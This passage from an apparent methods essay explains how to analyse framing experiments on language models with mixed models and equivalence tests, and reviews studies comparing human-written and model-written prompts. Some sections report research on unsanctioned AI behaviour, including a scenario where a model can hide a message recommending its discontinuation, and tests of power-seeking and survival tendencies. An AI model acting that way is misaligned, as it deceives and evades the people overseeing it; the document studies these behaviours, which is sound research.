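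Suppose the researcher treats all 32,000 responses as independent. Each set then has 8,000 responses per version. The correction rates are 30% and 46% in the human-written set, and 30% and 53% in the model-generated set. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far the estimate typically strays from the true value, is

√[(0.30 × 0.70 + 0.46 × 0.54 + 0.30 × 0.70 + 0.53 × 0.47) / 8,000] ≈ 0.011,

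or 1.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, so it runs from 5 to 9 points, and the difference looks secure.

That interval tells the researcher what to expect from running the same 16 pairs again. It is no guide to other wordings. The human-written effects range from 2 to 31 points, and eight other bookkeepers might have written more pairs like the weakest ones. To allow for this, the researcher reduces each pair to one number, its framing effect, and works from the spread of those numbers:

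√(10.4² / 8 + 2.7² / 8) ≈ 3.8 points.

With so few pairs, the multiplier also rises from 1.96 to about 2.3 under Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets to have different spreads. The 95% interval is now about −2 to 16, so the sources might not differ at all, or they might differ by twice the difference observed in the sample.

If the two sources had the same average effect, with spreads like these, the difference between two samples of eight pairs would still exceed 2.1 points in about 58% of experiments. Counting responses would wrongly lead to the conclusion that the difference is real in each of those experiments, although the analysis has a nominal error rate of 5%.

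The estimates for the individual sets change in the same way. Counting pairs gives a 95% interval of 7 to 25 points for the human-written effect and 21 to 25 points for the model-generated effect.

### The language-as-fixed-effect fallacy

Psychologists who study language had the same problem with words and sentences. They tested many people on a limited list of words and allowed for chance differences between the people, but not between the words. Herbert H. Clark criticised this practice in his 1973 paper *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy*. Statisticians call a factor fixed if the researcher only cares about the particular cases in the experiment, and random if those cases are a sample from a larger population. The fallacy is to treat the words as fixed in the analysis and then draw conclusions about language in general.

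In *Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing*, Barr, Levy and colleagues (2013) explain the point with an invented test of cat food. A manufacturer has seven cats, one for each day of the week. Each day for 28 days, that day's cat gets one recipe in the morning and another in the evening. The cats eat an average of 92.9 grams per meal of one recipe and 107.2 grams of the other. An ordinary t-test on the 56 meals gives *p* = 0.09, which might make someone fairly confident in the second recipe. But if two of the seven cats happen to love that recipe, they will eat more of it every week, and further weeks will not show what other cats like. In a framing experiment, the runs correspond to the meals and the variant pairs to the cats.

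Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, simulated experiments in which the treatment had no effect. In extreme cases, tests that accounted for variation among people or among words, but not both, gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2012), in *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology*, found the same neglect in another field. In studies of implicit attitudes, for example, participants see photographs of particular Black and white people, who represent everyone in those groups, but researchers seldom accounted for the choice of photographs. Judd and colleagues showed that this omission substantially biases the results and recommended mixed models, which can treat participants and stimuli as random at the same time.

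Nobody draws prompts at random from a list of all possible prompts, so it is unclear what population the eight pairs represent. This limits the conclusion to pairs that similar writers would produce from the same brief. Treating the pairs as fixed doesn't solve the problem, since it amounts to assuming that other wordings would give exactly the same average.

This works only if the pairs are comparable. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) treats prompt variants as interchangeable only if they measure the same thing and have the same task, content, answer format and scoring. The brief and the readers' checks are meant to meet these conditions. Even then, adding pairs does not average out a bias in the scoring method, because the bias affects every pair.

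### The statistical model

With one scenario and equal numbers of runs, it is enough to compute each pair's effect and compare the averages. With several scenarios, the researcher can fit one mixed model to all the responses. For pair *j* in scenario *k*, it is

log-odds = β<sub>0</sub> + β<sub>1</sub>·frame + β<sub>2</sub>·source + β<sub>3</sub>·frame·source + *a<sub>j</sub>* + *b<sub>j</sub>*·frame + *g<sub>k</sub>* + *h<sub>k</sub>*·frame.

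The left side is the logarithm of the odds that the target model takes the action. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so a rate of 30% means odds of 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43. "Frame" is 1 for a loss version and 0 for a gain version. "Source" is 1 for a model-generated pair and 0 for a human-written one.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| β<sub>0</sub> | The starting level, under human-written gain versions |
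| β<sub>1</sub>·frame | The framing effect in the human-written set |
| β<sub>2</sub>·source | How much more or less often the model acts under generated gain versions than under human-written ones |
| β<sub>3</sub>·frame·source | The source interaction (generated minus human-written) |
| *a<sub>j</sub>* | The tendency of pair *j* to encourage or discourage the action in both versions |
| *b<sub>j</sub>*·frame | How far the framing effect of pair *j* lies from the average for its source |
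| *g<sub>k</sub>* | The tendency of scenario *k* to encourage or discourage the action |
| *h<sub>k</sub>*·frame | How far the framing effect in scenario *k* lies from the average |

The framing effect is β<sub>1</sub> in the human-written set and β<sub>1</sub> + β<sub>3</sub> in the model-generated set. The terms in *a*, *b*, *g* and *h* are random effects. The researcher is interested in how widely they vary, not in their individual values, because this variation determines how uncertain the estimates of β<sub>1</sub> and β<sub>3</sub> are. Chance variation between runs needs no separate term because the statistical model predicts a probability rather than a definite response.

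The term *b<sub>j</sub>* corresponds to *w<sub>j</sub>* in the earlier equation. It is easy to leave out, but *a<sub>j</sub>* can't replace it, because *a<sub>j</sub>* raises or lowers both versions of a pair together and so largely cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other. Without *b<sub>j</sub>*, the analysis assumes that every pair in a set has the same framing effect, and in the invoice example it would give roughly the misleading interval of 5 to 9. Barr and colleagues found in simulations that models with this omission can have "catastrophically high" rates of false positives. They recommend including every random effect that the design allows for. If both sources write about every scenario, this means also letting the source interaction vary between scenarios. If some people write several pairs, the model also needs a random effect for the writer.

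The researcher should estimate a separate standard deviation of *b<sub>j</sub>* for each set, because the two differ widely here (10.4 and 2.7) and standard software usually assumes they are equal. They can also add a coefficient to test whether results change when the generator and the target model belong to the same family.

Researchers already use interaction terms of this kind. *Investigating the Influence of Prompt and Response Languages on LLM Content Generation* (2026) reports an experiment in which five models received prompts in English or Norwegian and answered in either language. After English prompts, Norwegian answers were about 224 words shorter than English ones. The interaction was +301 words, so after Norwegian prompts, Norwegian answers were about 76 words longer. An average over both prompt languages would have hidden this reversal. The analysis allows typical answer length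 to vary by question but assumes that language has the same effect on every question, the omission Barr and colleagues warn about. The reported certainty is therefore probably too high, but the interaction is more than 25 times its standard error and would most likely still be distinguishable from zero after correction.

### Percentage points or odds

The size of the source interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose the loss version raises the correction rate from 10% to 20% in one set and from 40% to 60% in the other. In percentage points, the framing effect is twice as large in the second set. In odds, the two effects are identical:

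(0.20 / 0.80) / (0.10 / 0.90) = 2.25 and (0.60 / 0.40) / (0.40 / 0.60) = 2.25.

Odds are often better for rare behaviour, where a rise from 1% to 5% is a much bigger change than a rise from 50% to 54%. Percentage points are better if the researcher wants to know how many more invoices the assistant will correct. The researcher should choose the scale before seeing the results. The choice matters less in the worked example because both sets start from about 30%.

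### Testing for agreement

The interval of −2 to 16 includes zero, so the difference between the sets is not statistically significant. This does not show that the sets agree, because the interval also includes differences of up to 16 points. With noisy enough data, the difference between any two sets would not be significant.

An equivalence test puts the burden of proof on agreement. The researcher first fixes an equivalence margin, which is the largest difference that will still count as agreement. Suppose it is 10 points here, because a smaller difference in correction rates would not matter to the bakery. The test starts from the assumption that the true difference lies outside the margin and checks whether the data rule this out on both sides:

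- For a difference of −10 or below, the estimate is (7 + 10) / 3.8 ≈ 4.5 standard errors away.
- For a difference of +10 or above, it is (10 − 7) / 3.8 ≈ 0.8 standard errors away.

With this many pairs, each distance must be at least 1.86 to pass a test at the 5% level. The data easily rule out a large difference in favour of the human-written set, but they don't rule out a large one in favour of the model-generated set.

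A quicker way to get the same answer is to check whether the 90% interval lies entirely inside the margin. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error at its own end. Here the 90% interval is about 0 to 14, which extends beyond 10, so the experiment has shown neither that the sets differ nor that they agree, and the researcher should report it as inconclusive. With a margin of 15, the same data would have shown agreement, so the researcher has to fix the margin in advance.

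### More pairs or more runs

The researcher could try to settle the matter by running the existing pairs more often or by collecting new ones. For one set, the squared standard error of the average effect is

(σ<sub>w</sub>² + σ<sub>e</sub>² / *R*) / *J*,

where σ<sub>w</sub> is the spread of the true effects across wordings, σ<sub>e</sub>² / *R* is the chance variation left in a pair's effect after *R* runs per version, and *J* is the number of pairs. More runs shrink only the second term, while more pairs shrink everything.

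At 1,000 runs per version, chance variation gives each pair's effect a standard deviation of only about 2.1 points. In the human-written set, it accounts for about 4.5 of the total variance of 108. The table, which assumes that the means and the spreads across wordings stay the same, shows that removing chance variation completely would change almost nothing.

| Pairs per source | Runs per version | Total responses | 90% interval for the difference |
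|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,000 | 32,000 | −0.1 to 14.1 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 320,000 | 0.1 to 13.9 |
| 37 | 216 | about 32,000 | 3.6 to 10.4 |
| 37 | 1,000 | 148,000 | 4.0 to 10.0 |

Increasing the number of runs tenfold moves each end of the interval by about 0.2 points. Spreading the original 32,000 responses over 37 pairs per source narrows the interval by more than half without requiring more responses, though someone has to write and check the new pairs. With 37 pairs and 1,000 runs, the interval just fits inside the margin, with an upper end of 9.97. The 95% interval would then be about 3 to 11, which excludes zero. The sets would therefore differ, but by less than the margin the researcher had chosen.

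The figure of 37 pairs per source is optimistic for planning. Even if the true difference is exactly 7 points, the estimate will vary from sample to sample, so the interval would fit inside the margin only about half the time. An 80% chance would require about 80 pairs per source. The standard deviation is also uncertain, because an estimate of 10.4 from eight pairs is compatible with a true value from about 7 to 21. Over that range, the figure of 37 could become about 20 to 140.

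The new pairs don't have to be split evenly, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the human-written set. Keeping the eight generated pairs and collecting 48 human-written ones would also bring the interval inside the margin, with a total of 56 pairs instead of 74. This only makes sense if the generated pairs really vary as little as they appear to.

Matching the sets by scenario can also help. Suppose the eight effects in each row of the first table came from eight different scenarios, in the same order, with each source writing one pair per scenario. Subtracting one set's effect from the other's within each scenario gives differences of 2, 16, −5, 5, 14, −2, 18 and 8. Their average is still 7, but the standard error falls from 3.8 to 3.0, because scenarios with a large effect in one set tend to have a large effect in the other, and subtraction removes this shared variation.

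Repetition has a well-known limit in experiments on people. *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments in which samples of participants respond to samples of stimuli* reports that adding participants does not usually bring the chance of detecting a real effect close to certainty. The chance levels off at a ceiling that depends on the stimuli and can be low.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured a similar ceiling for language models on a set of programming tasks. Its measure is the intraclass correlation ρ, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between tasks and not between runs of the same task. It ranged from 0.59 to 0.95 depending on the model. Running one task *n* times is worth

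*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

separate tasks that each run once. However large *n* becomes, this never exceeds 1 / ρ, which is 1.7 tasks at a correlation of 0.59 and 1.05 at 0.95. These figures are for test scores, and the correlation for framing effects could be quite different, so a small pilot with several pairs is the best way to plan the main run.

### The spread depends on the wordings in the sample

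All these calculations rely on the measured spread between pairs, and a researcher can make that spread small by choosing pairs that hardly differ. Fish, Shephard and colleagues (2026), in *EconEvals*, asked models to choose for a user between $100 now and a larger sum later (the paper gives the delay as one month in the method and one year in the results). They used the choices to work out the annual interest rate that best described each model's patience. To test whether the rate depended on the prompt, they added a sentence giving the user's name and tried 36 names with six models. The choice of model explained 97.9% of the variance in the rates, while the choice of prompt explained 0.31%, no more than chance would produce (*p* = 0.73).

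Fish and colleagues conclude that changes to the prompt have little effect on the rate. Their evidence supports this for changes to names, but all 36 prompts describe the choice in the same words. The rate might change much more if the prompt referred to "giving up" $100 today, for example.

The percentage is also a share of the total variation. The six models differed widely in patience, so even a noticeable effect of wording could have been a small percentage. An average over models can also hide an effect in one of them. When the researchers compared groups of names, Gemini 3 Pro Preview gave different rates for men's and women's names, while the other five models showed no significant differences by gender or race.

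The same thing could happen with the invoice if a researcher took the human-written pair with the 31-point effect and made eight copies that differed only in the supplier's name. If the name has no influence, the eight effects will differ only by chance, and the 95% interval will be about 29 to 33 points. That narrow interval applies only to one bookkeeper's sentence. The average effect over eight bookkeepers was 16 points.

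This is also a reason to be suspicious of the model-generated set. Its variance is 7.4, of which about 4.6 is chance variation between runs, so differences in wording contribute a standard deviation of only about 1.7 points. Either the effect is stable across eight quite different pairs, or the generator wrote nearly the same pair eight times. Both would produce the same low variance, so the researcher has to check the pairs for near-duplicates.

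Having only a few wordings is a problem even when they clearly differ. Awuni and colleagues averaged the effects of their three wordings and got 30.4 points. The 95% interval was 20.7 to 42.0 when they allowed for the choice of both wordings and questions. They warn that three wordings are too few for this interval to cover prompts they did not try.

### Varying many features at once

Loss and gain versions of a prompt may have different effects because of other features, such as whether the prompt names an action. Testing each feature separately would take a long time. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 features together. It studied unsanctioned behaviour, meaning actions that break norms or go against what people want, in 11 simulated environments. In one, a model sorts messages for a chief executive and can hide one that recommends discontinuing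 the model.

The features included whether the model had a stated goal, whether this goal conflicted with the company's, whether someone would review its actions, and the date. For each run, the researchers drew a value for every feature at random and independently of the others. Each of the 628,653 runs, from 23 models, therefore provided information about nearly all the features at once (some environments could not include all 12). The researchers then fitted the model

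odds of unsanctioned behaviour = exp(*b* + *c*<sub>1</sub>(*F*<sub>1</sub>) + … + *c*<sub>12</sub>(*F*<sub>12</sub>)),

where *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>12</sub> are the features, each *c* is the effect of a feature's value, and *b* is a starting level that differs for each combination of model and environment. Because the effects add up inside the exponential, they multiply the odds. If the starting rate is 5% and two features each double the odds, one of them alone raises the rate to about 9.5% and both together raise it to about 17%.

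In the pooled analysis, the starting level *b* can vary between environments, but each *c* is the same in all of them. This is the same simplification as leaving out *b<sub>j</sub>* in the model for variant pairs, and it affected the results. Much of the especially large effect of goal conflict on recent Claude models came from a single environment, in which a user asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips. When the researchers removed this environment and three others they considered ambiguous, the effects of stated goals and goal conflict became much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

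Järviniemi and colleagues discuss a better approach, in which a model's sensitivity in each environment is treated as one draw from a wider distribution, so a large sample from one environment counts as a single data point. They did not use it because it would have needed many more environments than they could build. Instead, they gave less weight to environments based on the same scenario. Three such variations each received a weight of 1/√3, or about 0.58. A researcher with several paraphrases of one seed pair could use similar weights.

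The study also left out interactions between features. A few exploratory tests found no significant ones, and the researchers expected interactions to be smaller than the main effects and harder to estimate. A comparison of prompt sources has to include interactions, because it is meant to measure the interaction with source.

The method could still be useful for the invoice experiment if the researcher assigned features at random in the brief, asking some bookkeepers and some generators to mention correcting the charge and asking others not to. The researcher could then use the model to estimate the effect of mentioning the correction separately from the effect of the source. This is much harder with pairs that already exist. If nearly all the generated pairs mention the correction and hardly any human-written ones do, the data contain too few exceptions to show whether the mention or the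 source matters.

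## What comparisons of human-written and model-generated prompts have found

Researchers have compared human-written and model-written prompts several times, usually to study something other than framing. Most of these comparisons measure task performance (how often a model answers correctly), while others measure stated preferences (what a model says it would do or think). Two experiments on gain and loss wording are more relevant, but in neither did people and models independently write full variant pairs. The other comparisons still show how the writer can change an outcome and how easily something else can be mistaken for an effect of the writer.

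### Inconsistent results with both kinds of paraphrase

Benchmarks used to give each task a single instruction. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the results depended on that instruction's wording. GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrased the instructions for 25 tasks. The researchers checked the paraphrases by hand and discarded about one in eight, which left about 175 per task. They then ranked up to 16 open models under each paraphrase.

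Kendall's W, the measure of consistency, is 1 if every paraphrase ranks the models in the same order and close to 0 if the rankings have nothing in common. It ranged from 0.27 to 0.87. Changing one word, "excludes" to "lacks", lowered the accuracy of Flan-T5-large by 28 points on average and raised that of Flan-T5-XL by 46.

Leaked instructions could explain the inconsistent rankings. If only some wordings were in the training data, a model might do better on those, and the inconsistency would come from exposure rather than sensitivity to wording. Mizrahi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on 14 other tasks, using 7 to 12 paraphrases per task that people had written after the models were trained. The rankings were again inconsistent.

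| Tasks | Who wrote the paraphrases | Lowest W | Median W | Highest W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 simple language tasks | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.27 | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| 15 hard reasoning tasks | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| 14 mixed tasks | People | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.91 |

Leaked paraphrases are thus unlikely to explain the inconsistency as a whole, but leaked originals could still play a part. In a smaller test with four OpenAI models, the benchmark's own instruction beat the average paraphrase in 72.5% of cases, and for davinci it added 21 points on average. This would be expected if the models had seen the originals in training, but the benchmark's builders may also just have written clear instructions.

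The two groups of paraphrases cover mostly different tasks, so the table does not show that people and models write equally variable paraphrases. Logical deduction puzzles are the only kind of task in both groups. On these, the human-written paraphrases gave more consistent rankings (0.91 against 0.74 to 0.82), but one kind of task is weak evidence. These results all concern task performance. For many of the tasks, the researchers also required an exact match with the expected answer, so some of the inconsistency in both groups may come from scoring.

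*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* found that gpt-oss-120B showed the textbook framing effect only when the prompt named the experiment. The effect was then larger on invented scenarios unrelated to medicine (79 points) than on the textbook scenario (62 points). A model that simply reproduced the textbook percentages should have shown the larger effect on the textbook scenario. The model may have learned more generally that a framing experiment is supposed to produce a difference between gains and losses. The test used only one pair of scenarios per subject area, so the order of the two figures could change with other scenarios. But if the model did learn this general pattern, new wording would not stop it from reproducing the pattern, whether a person or a model wrote the prompts.

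### The same guidelines for 15 people and 15 models

Arabzadeh and Clarke (2025), in *A Human-AI Comparative Analysis of Prompt Sensitivity in LLM-Based Relevance Judgment*, ran a comparison much closer to the design in the earlier sections. They gave the same guidelines to 15 people and 15 models and asked each to write prompts for judging search results. The people had at least a master's degree in computer science and a publication on information retrieval, and each received a $10 gift card. Every writer had to produce prompts for three tasks:

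- binary: decide whether a passage is relevant to a search query
- graded: rate its relevance from 0 to 3
- pairwise: decide which of two passages is more relevant

The researchers dropped unusable prompts from three people and three models, leaving 12 human-written and 12 model-written prompts per task. They then ran every prompt on GPT-4o and two small models, LLaMA 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, to judge passages from two collections that human assessors had already labelled.

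For binary and graded judgements, the table gives agreement with the assessors as Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For pairwise judgements, it gives the share of pairs in which the model chose the better passage in both orders.

| Judging model | Task | Model-written prompts: mean (variance) | Human-written prompts: mean (variance) |
|---|---|---|---|
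| GPT-4o | Binary | 0.434 (0.003) | 0.270 (0.098) |
| GPT-4o | Graded | 0.215 (0.001) | 0.215 (0.001) |
| GPT-4o | Pairwise | 0.849 (0.000) | 0.578 (0.139) |
| LLaMA 3.2 | Binary | 0.303 (0.010) | 0.167 (0.041) |
| LLaMA 3.2 | Graded | 0.033 (0.002) | 0.102 (0.003) |
| LLaMA 3.2 | Pairwise | 0.439 (0.066) | 0.330 (0.073) |
| Mistral | Binary | 0.405 (0.001) | 0.243 (0.051) |
| Mistral | Graded | 0.008 (0.004) | 0.004 (0.005) |
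| Mistral | Pairwise | 0.574 (0.014) | 0.442 (0.073) |

On the binary and pairwise tasks, all three judging models agreed with the assessors more on average, and with less variance, when given the model-written prompts. The model-written prompts had no such advantage on graded judgements, where GPT-4o did equally well with both sets, Mistral hardly agreed with the assessors, and LLaMA did better with the human-written prompts.

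Twelve prompts per source is a small sample. Counting each prompt as one observation, the difference of 0.164 for GPT-4o on the binary task has a 95% interval of roughly −0.04 to 0.36, so the advantage of the model-written prompts could be due to chance. The interval for its pairwise difference is about 0.03 to 0.51. The advantage of the human-written prompts for LLaMA on the graded task is only 0.069 but more certain, with an interval of about 0.03 to 0.11. These intervals are rough because the variances combine two collections of passages.

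The paper's discussion does not always match these numbers. It describes graded judgements as highly sensitive to the prompt and binary and pairwise judgements as the least sensitive, but with human-written prompts the variance was 0.001 to 0.005 for graded judgements and 0.041 to 0.139 for the other two. The description is easier to defend for the two small models, whose graded agreement was so close to zero that small changes were proportionally large. The discussion also describes GPT-4o's variance as consistently low, but the two largest variances in the table are for GPT-4o with human-written prompts.

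### Narrow wording or failed prompts?

One of two plausible explanations for the low variance of the model-written prompts is that their wording was similar. Arabzadeh and Clarke found that people used a more varied vocabulary than the models, and that the model-written prompts led to more similar judgements than the human-written ones. If 12 models write nearly the same prompt, the results will be nearly the same. But this does not explain the higher mean, unless the shared wording also happened to be good. It also fits the graded task badly, because the same writers produced those prompts, yet the variance with GPT-4o was 0.001 for both the human-written and model-written sets.

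The other explanation is that some human-written prompts failed outright. Several prompts led to answers such as "The passage is relevant, so the answer is: 1" when the scoring program required just "1". The researchers inspected and cleaned up the output, which should have fixed most of these cases, but the variances suggest that some prompts still did not work.

If a group of scores lies between 0 and a maximum *M* and has the mean μ, its variance cannot be larger than μ(*M* − μ). Suppose that no human-written pairwise prompt did better with GPT-4o than the average model-written one, so that *M* = 0.849. The largest possible variance is then

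0.578 × (0.849 − 0.578) ≈ 0.157.

The actual variance is 0.139, which is so close to the limit that most scores must lie near one end of the range or the other. If about 70% of the prompts scored near 0.82 and 30% scored near zero, the mean and variance would match the reported values. In that case, eight or nine of the 12 human-written prompts worked about as well as the model-written ones, and three or four failed almost completely.

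A score near zero is also lower than guessing would give, since a model that guesses picks the better passage in both orders 25% of the time. A model scores zero if it always picks whichever passage comes first or if the program cannot read its answers, and neither problem indicates much about how well the model judges relevance.

The results on the binary task are similar. If all the human-written prompts had scored between 0 and the model-written average of 0.434, their variance could not have been much above 0.044, but it was 0.098. At least one must have scored well above that average or below zero. A score below zero means less agreement than chance, which swapping the labels "relevant" and "not relevant" would produce. This is inferred from means and variances, so other patterns are possible, but failed prompts explain the results better than a general weakness of human writing does.

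Researchers can fix the problem of failed prompts. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, Hua and colleagues used a scoring program that recognises different ways of writing the same expression. Model rankings were then as consistent across prompt templates as when a second model judged the answers (correlation 0.96 in both cases).

In a framing experiment, a program's failure to read the answers would be harder to notice, because a pair appears to have no framing effect if the program cannot read the answers to either version. A few such pairs in the human-written set would lower its average effect and increase its spread, so the framing effect would appear to depend on the source of the prompts. Researchers should therefore count the unreadable answers for each pair and report the counts by source.

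The study also shows that the label "human-written" can cover very different prompts. For graded judgements, the researchers included UMBRELA, an existing prompt that reproduces the one behind Microsoft's Bing relevance assessor. It did consistently well with all three judging models, which the researchers attributed to how it breaks relevance into smaller questions. UMBRELA and an unrevised prompt written for a gift card are both human-written, but they provide different evidence about what people can write.

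### Easier questions, from a different brief

The reading-comprehension study by Gill and colleagues also measured task performance, using questions written by crowdworkers and questions generated by GPT-4 Turbo. On DROP, a set of questions that require counting or arithmetic, five models scored 17 to 24 points higher on the generated questions than on the human-written ones.

The crowdworkers and GPT-4 Turbo worked from different instructions, however. The model did badly with the crowdworkers' instructions, so the researchers developed new prompts that divided the work into steps, and they used further calls to the model to filter out questions that broke the rules. They suspect that this may have made the questions more valid but also easier. Part of the difference could therefore come from the instructions and filters, and people with equally detailed instructions might also have written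 easier questions.

The generated material often did better on quality checks. For one type of rewording, language-processing researchers who saw human-written and generated items side by side judged 77% of the generated ones valid, compared with 65% of the human-written ones. The generated items followed the rules more closely, while crowdworkers interpreted the rules in slightly different ways and sometimes added flourishes. Two sets can therefore both pass the readers' checks described earlier, one more easily than the other, without being equivalent for the model under test.

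Gill and colleagues also concluded that generated questions cannot replace human-written ones even for ranking models. On CondaQA, which tests the understanding of negation, they counted how often a model answered a question correctly for all four versions of a passage. Llama 3.3 came first of five models with the human-written material, at 51.2%, and last with the generated material, at 36.4%. But the published percentages fit samples of only 43 and 44 groups of passages, so Llama went from 22 correct groups to 16, which could easily happen by chance. The difference on DROP is more convincing because all five models showed it.

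### A 63-point gap in stated preferences

Some of the largest reported differences concern what models say about themselves. Anthropic's *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022) introduced tests written by language models, and crowdworkers agreed with 90–100% of the labels. One collection from this project contains 24,500 multiple-choice questions about risks from advanced AI, in 16 categories such as desire for power or survival. Humans wrote roughly a third of the questions.

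Researchers who re-analysed the collection in 2024 put its human-written and model-written questions to GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku and counted how often each model chose the answer that indicates the risky tendency. The rates for the two sets differed by an average of 14 percentage points for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Haiku, though they should have been similar if the sets measured the same thing. In the most extreme case, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to 25% of the human-written questions and 88% of the model-written ones.

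The differences were statistically significant in 14 of the 16 categories, but that test compared four repeated runs of the same questions, so it only rules out chance between runs. With about 1,500 questions per category, the wording of any single question hardly affects the results, but a habit that runs through all of one writer's questions does. The re-analysis found several such habits.

The human-written questions had fixed headings, always ended with "Answer:" and sometimes offered up to eight options, while the model-written ones had varying headings, never ended with "Answer:" and always offered two options. The number of options alone can change the result, because a model that picks at random will choose the power-seeking answer half the time from two options but only an eighth of the time from eight. A few of the model-written options also contained hints about which answer was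 the power-seeking one.

The human-written and model-generated questions also differed in topic. A simple classifier could identify the human-written questions from their embeddings with 99% accuracy. The sets seemed to differ in formality, in how closely they referred to the real world, and in how much they covered subjects such as politics and the economy.

Finally, the answer keys for power-seeking and wealth-seeking were inverted, so the harmless answer counted as the risky one. If the 88% comes from an inverted key, Haiku chose the power-seeking answer to only 12% of the model-written questions, and the gap would shrink from 63 to 13 percentage points and change direction. However, crowdworkers agreed with at least 90% of the labels, which is hard to reconcile with a fully inverted key unless the mistake was introduced after their check.

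Inverted keys cannot explain the average gap, though. Haiku's average over 16 categories was 23 points, and no category had a gap above 63. Even if both faulty categories had gaps that large, the other 14 would have an average of at least

(16 × 23 − 2 × 63) / 14 ≈ 17 points.

The researchers then had a newer model write the questions again from the original definitions and examples. They extracted the main topics of the human-written questions and told the model to write about those, and the average gap fell to 2–3 points. The gap only became this small after they added the topics, which suggests that a good part of it came from differences in topic. But the new questions also came from a much better generator and had a uniform format, so the result does not show how much each change contributed.

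The drawback of matching topics was that the human-written questions did not cover everything the researchers wanted to test. The researchers therefore left the topic list out of their final version. A model acting as judge also gave the human-written questions a lower average quality score than the original model-written ones (7.2 against 8.1 out of 10). Neither set was a reliable standard for the other. The re-analysis also did not test framing, because it never described the same situation in two ways.

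### Personas and simulated votes

The text around a question can also shift the answers. A persona is a description of a person, and a model that receives one answers survey questions as that person might. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch*, compared four kinds, with increasing amounts of model-written content:

- census data only, such as age, sex, race and state
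- the same data plus facts such as income and education, which a model chose from fixed lists
- those facts plus opinions and tastes, such as political views and hobbies, in the model's own words
- a free description that a model wrote from the census data

Researchers generated about a million personas with six open models and simulated US presidential elections with 1,000 personas per state. In one simulation of the 2024 election, Llama 3.1 70B both wrote the personas and cast the votes. Personas with census data alone came closest to the actual result. As the personas included more model-written content, the vote moved further left, until the Democratic candidate won every state.

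Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections drifted the same way, although the models had probably seen those results in training. To test whether the drift depended on one model, the researchers also had each model vote using personas written by the others. They scored each simulation by how close its vote shares were to the real ones, so a simulated share of 60% and a real share of 50% would score 0.9. Here too, scores were generally worse when personas had more model-written content. Yi-34B was an exception to the political pattern, as its simulated voters leaned right.

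The effect also appeared outside politics. Personas with more model-written content were more likely to prefer an expensive environmentally friendly car to a cheaper one, and *La La Land* to *Transformers*. Looking for a cause, Li and colleagues found that the persona descriptions became more positive and more subjective as the models added detail. Words like "love", "proud" and "community" were common, while hardship was rarely mentioned. As with the survey answers mentioned earlier, this positive slant could soften the loss version of a prompt.

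This design has a weakness as a comparison of human and model writers because the personas with more model-written text were also longer and more detailed, and there were no human-written descriptions of the same length. The drift could come from what models write or from adding detail to a persona, whoever writes it.

Personas based on data from real people are a partial check. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested two open models on more than 70,000 respondent-question pairs from the US data of the World Values Survey, a large international opinion survey. Giving the models a persona with several attributes did not clearly improve the overall match with the real answers, and often made it significantly worse. The match hardly changed for most questions, while a few questions and some underrepresented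 groups accounted for much of the distortion.

Persona prompts can therefore distort answers even without an invented biography. This weakens the argument that the model's writing alone is to blame, but it does not explain why the simulated votes moved steadily in one direction as models wrote more. Testing whether the model's writing caused that shift would require human-written and model-written descriptions of the same people, with the same length and facts. Both studies measured how well simulated answers match real ones, and neither varied the framing of a question.

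### Two experiments on gain and loss wording

Zhang and colleagues tested framing with two versions of each prompt, one stating the chance that a decision would turn out well and the other the chance that it would not. Seven models answered yes, no or uncertain. Their answers changed between the two versions in 32.4% of cases, nearly always to or from "uncertain", and switched directly between yes and no in only 0.6%.

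The researchers rewrote 32 scenarios by hand in a conversational style and tested three models with both versions to see whether the effect depended on the fixed templates used for GPT-5's scenarios. The advice changed in 36.8% of comparisons with the templates and 34.2% with the conversational prompts, and the interval for the 2.6-point difference includes zero. Loss wording also raised the models' risk ratings by 0.363 on a scale from 1 to 5 in both styles.

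The effect thus persisted when the style and, in part, the writer changed. But the researchers only rewrote the story around the framed sentence. They inserted the gain or loss version of the sentence stating the probability into a gap in each conversational prompt, so the manipulation itself did not come from a new writer. In both styles, for instance, only the loss version contains the word "not". If that word affects the answers, it does so in both sets, just as a flaw in a seed prompt carries over to its paraphrases. The experiment is good evidence that the framing effect does not depend on the surrounding story, but weak evidence about what would happen if people wrote the framed sentences themselves.

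The similar averages may also hide differences between models. With the conversational prompts, Gemini 2.5 Pro's advice changed in 14.1% of comparisons, compared with 32.6% in the main experiment, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's changed in 32.0%, compared with 22.8%. Some of this could come from the choice of scenarios, since only the main experiment used all 240.

In the experiment by Chandramouli and Gernand, a model did reword the framed sentences. Claude Opus 5.5, which was not among the tested models, wrote the two paraphrases of each scenario. The paper does not report an average for the paraphrases alone, but its figures allow one to work it out. One of its results is the average framing effect over four equally large groups of runs: the original scenarios in the researchers' wording, the same scenarios in each of the two paraphrases, and a mirrored version in which gains and losses change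 places, again in the researchers' wording. Another result covers only the two groups in the researchers' wording. It follows that

effect in the paraphrases = 2 × (average of all four groups) − (average of the two groups in the researchers' wording).

For GPT-4.1, this gives 2 × 59 − 62 = 56 points. The table shows the results for all six models when the prompt contained no extra information. Because the published figures are rounded, the right-hand column can be off by one or two points.

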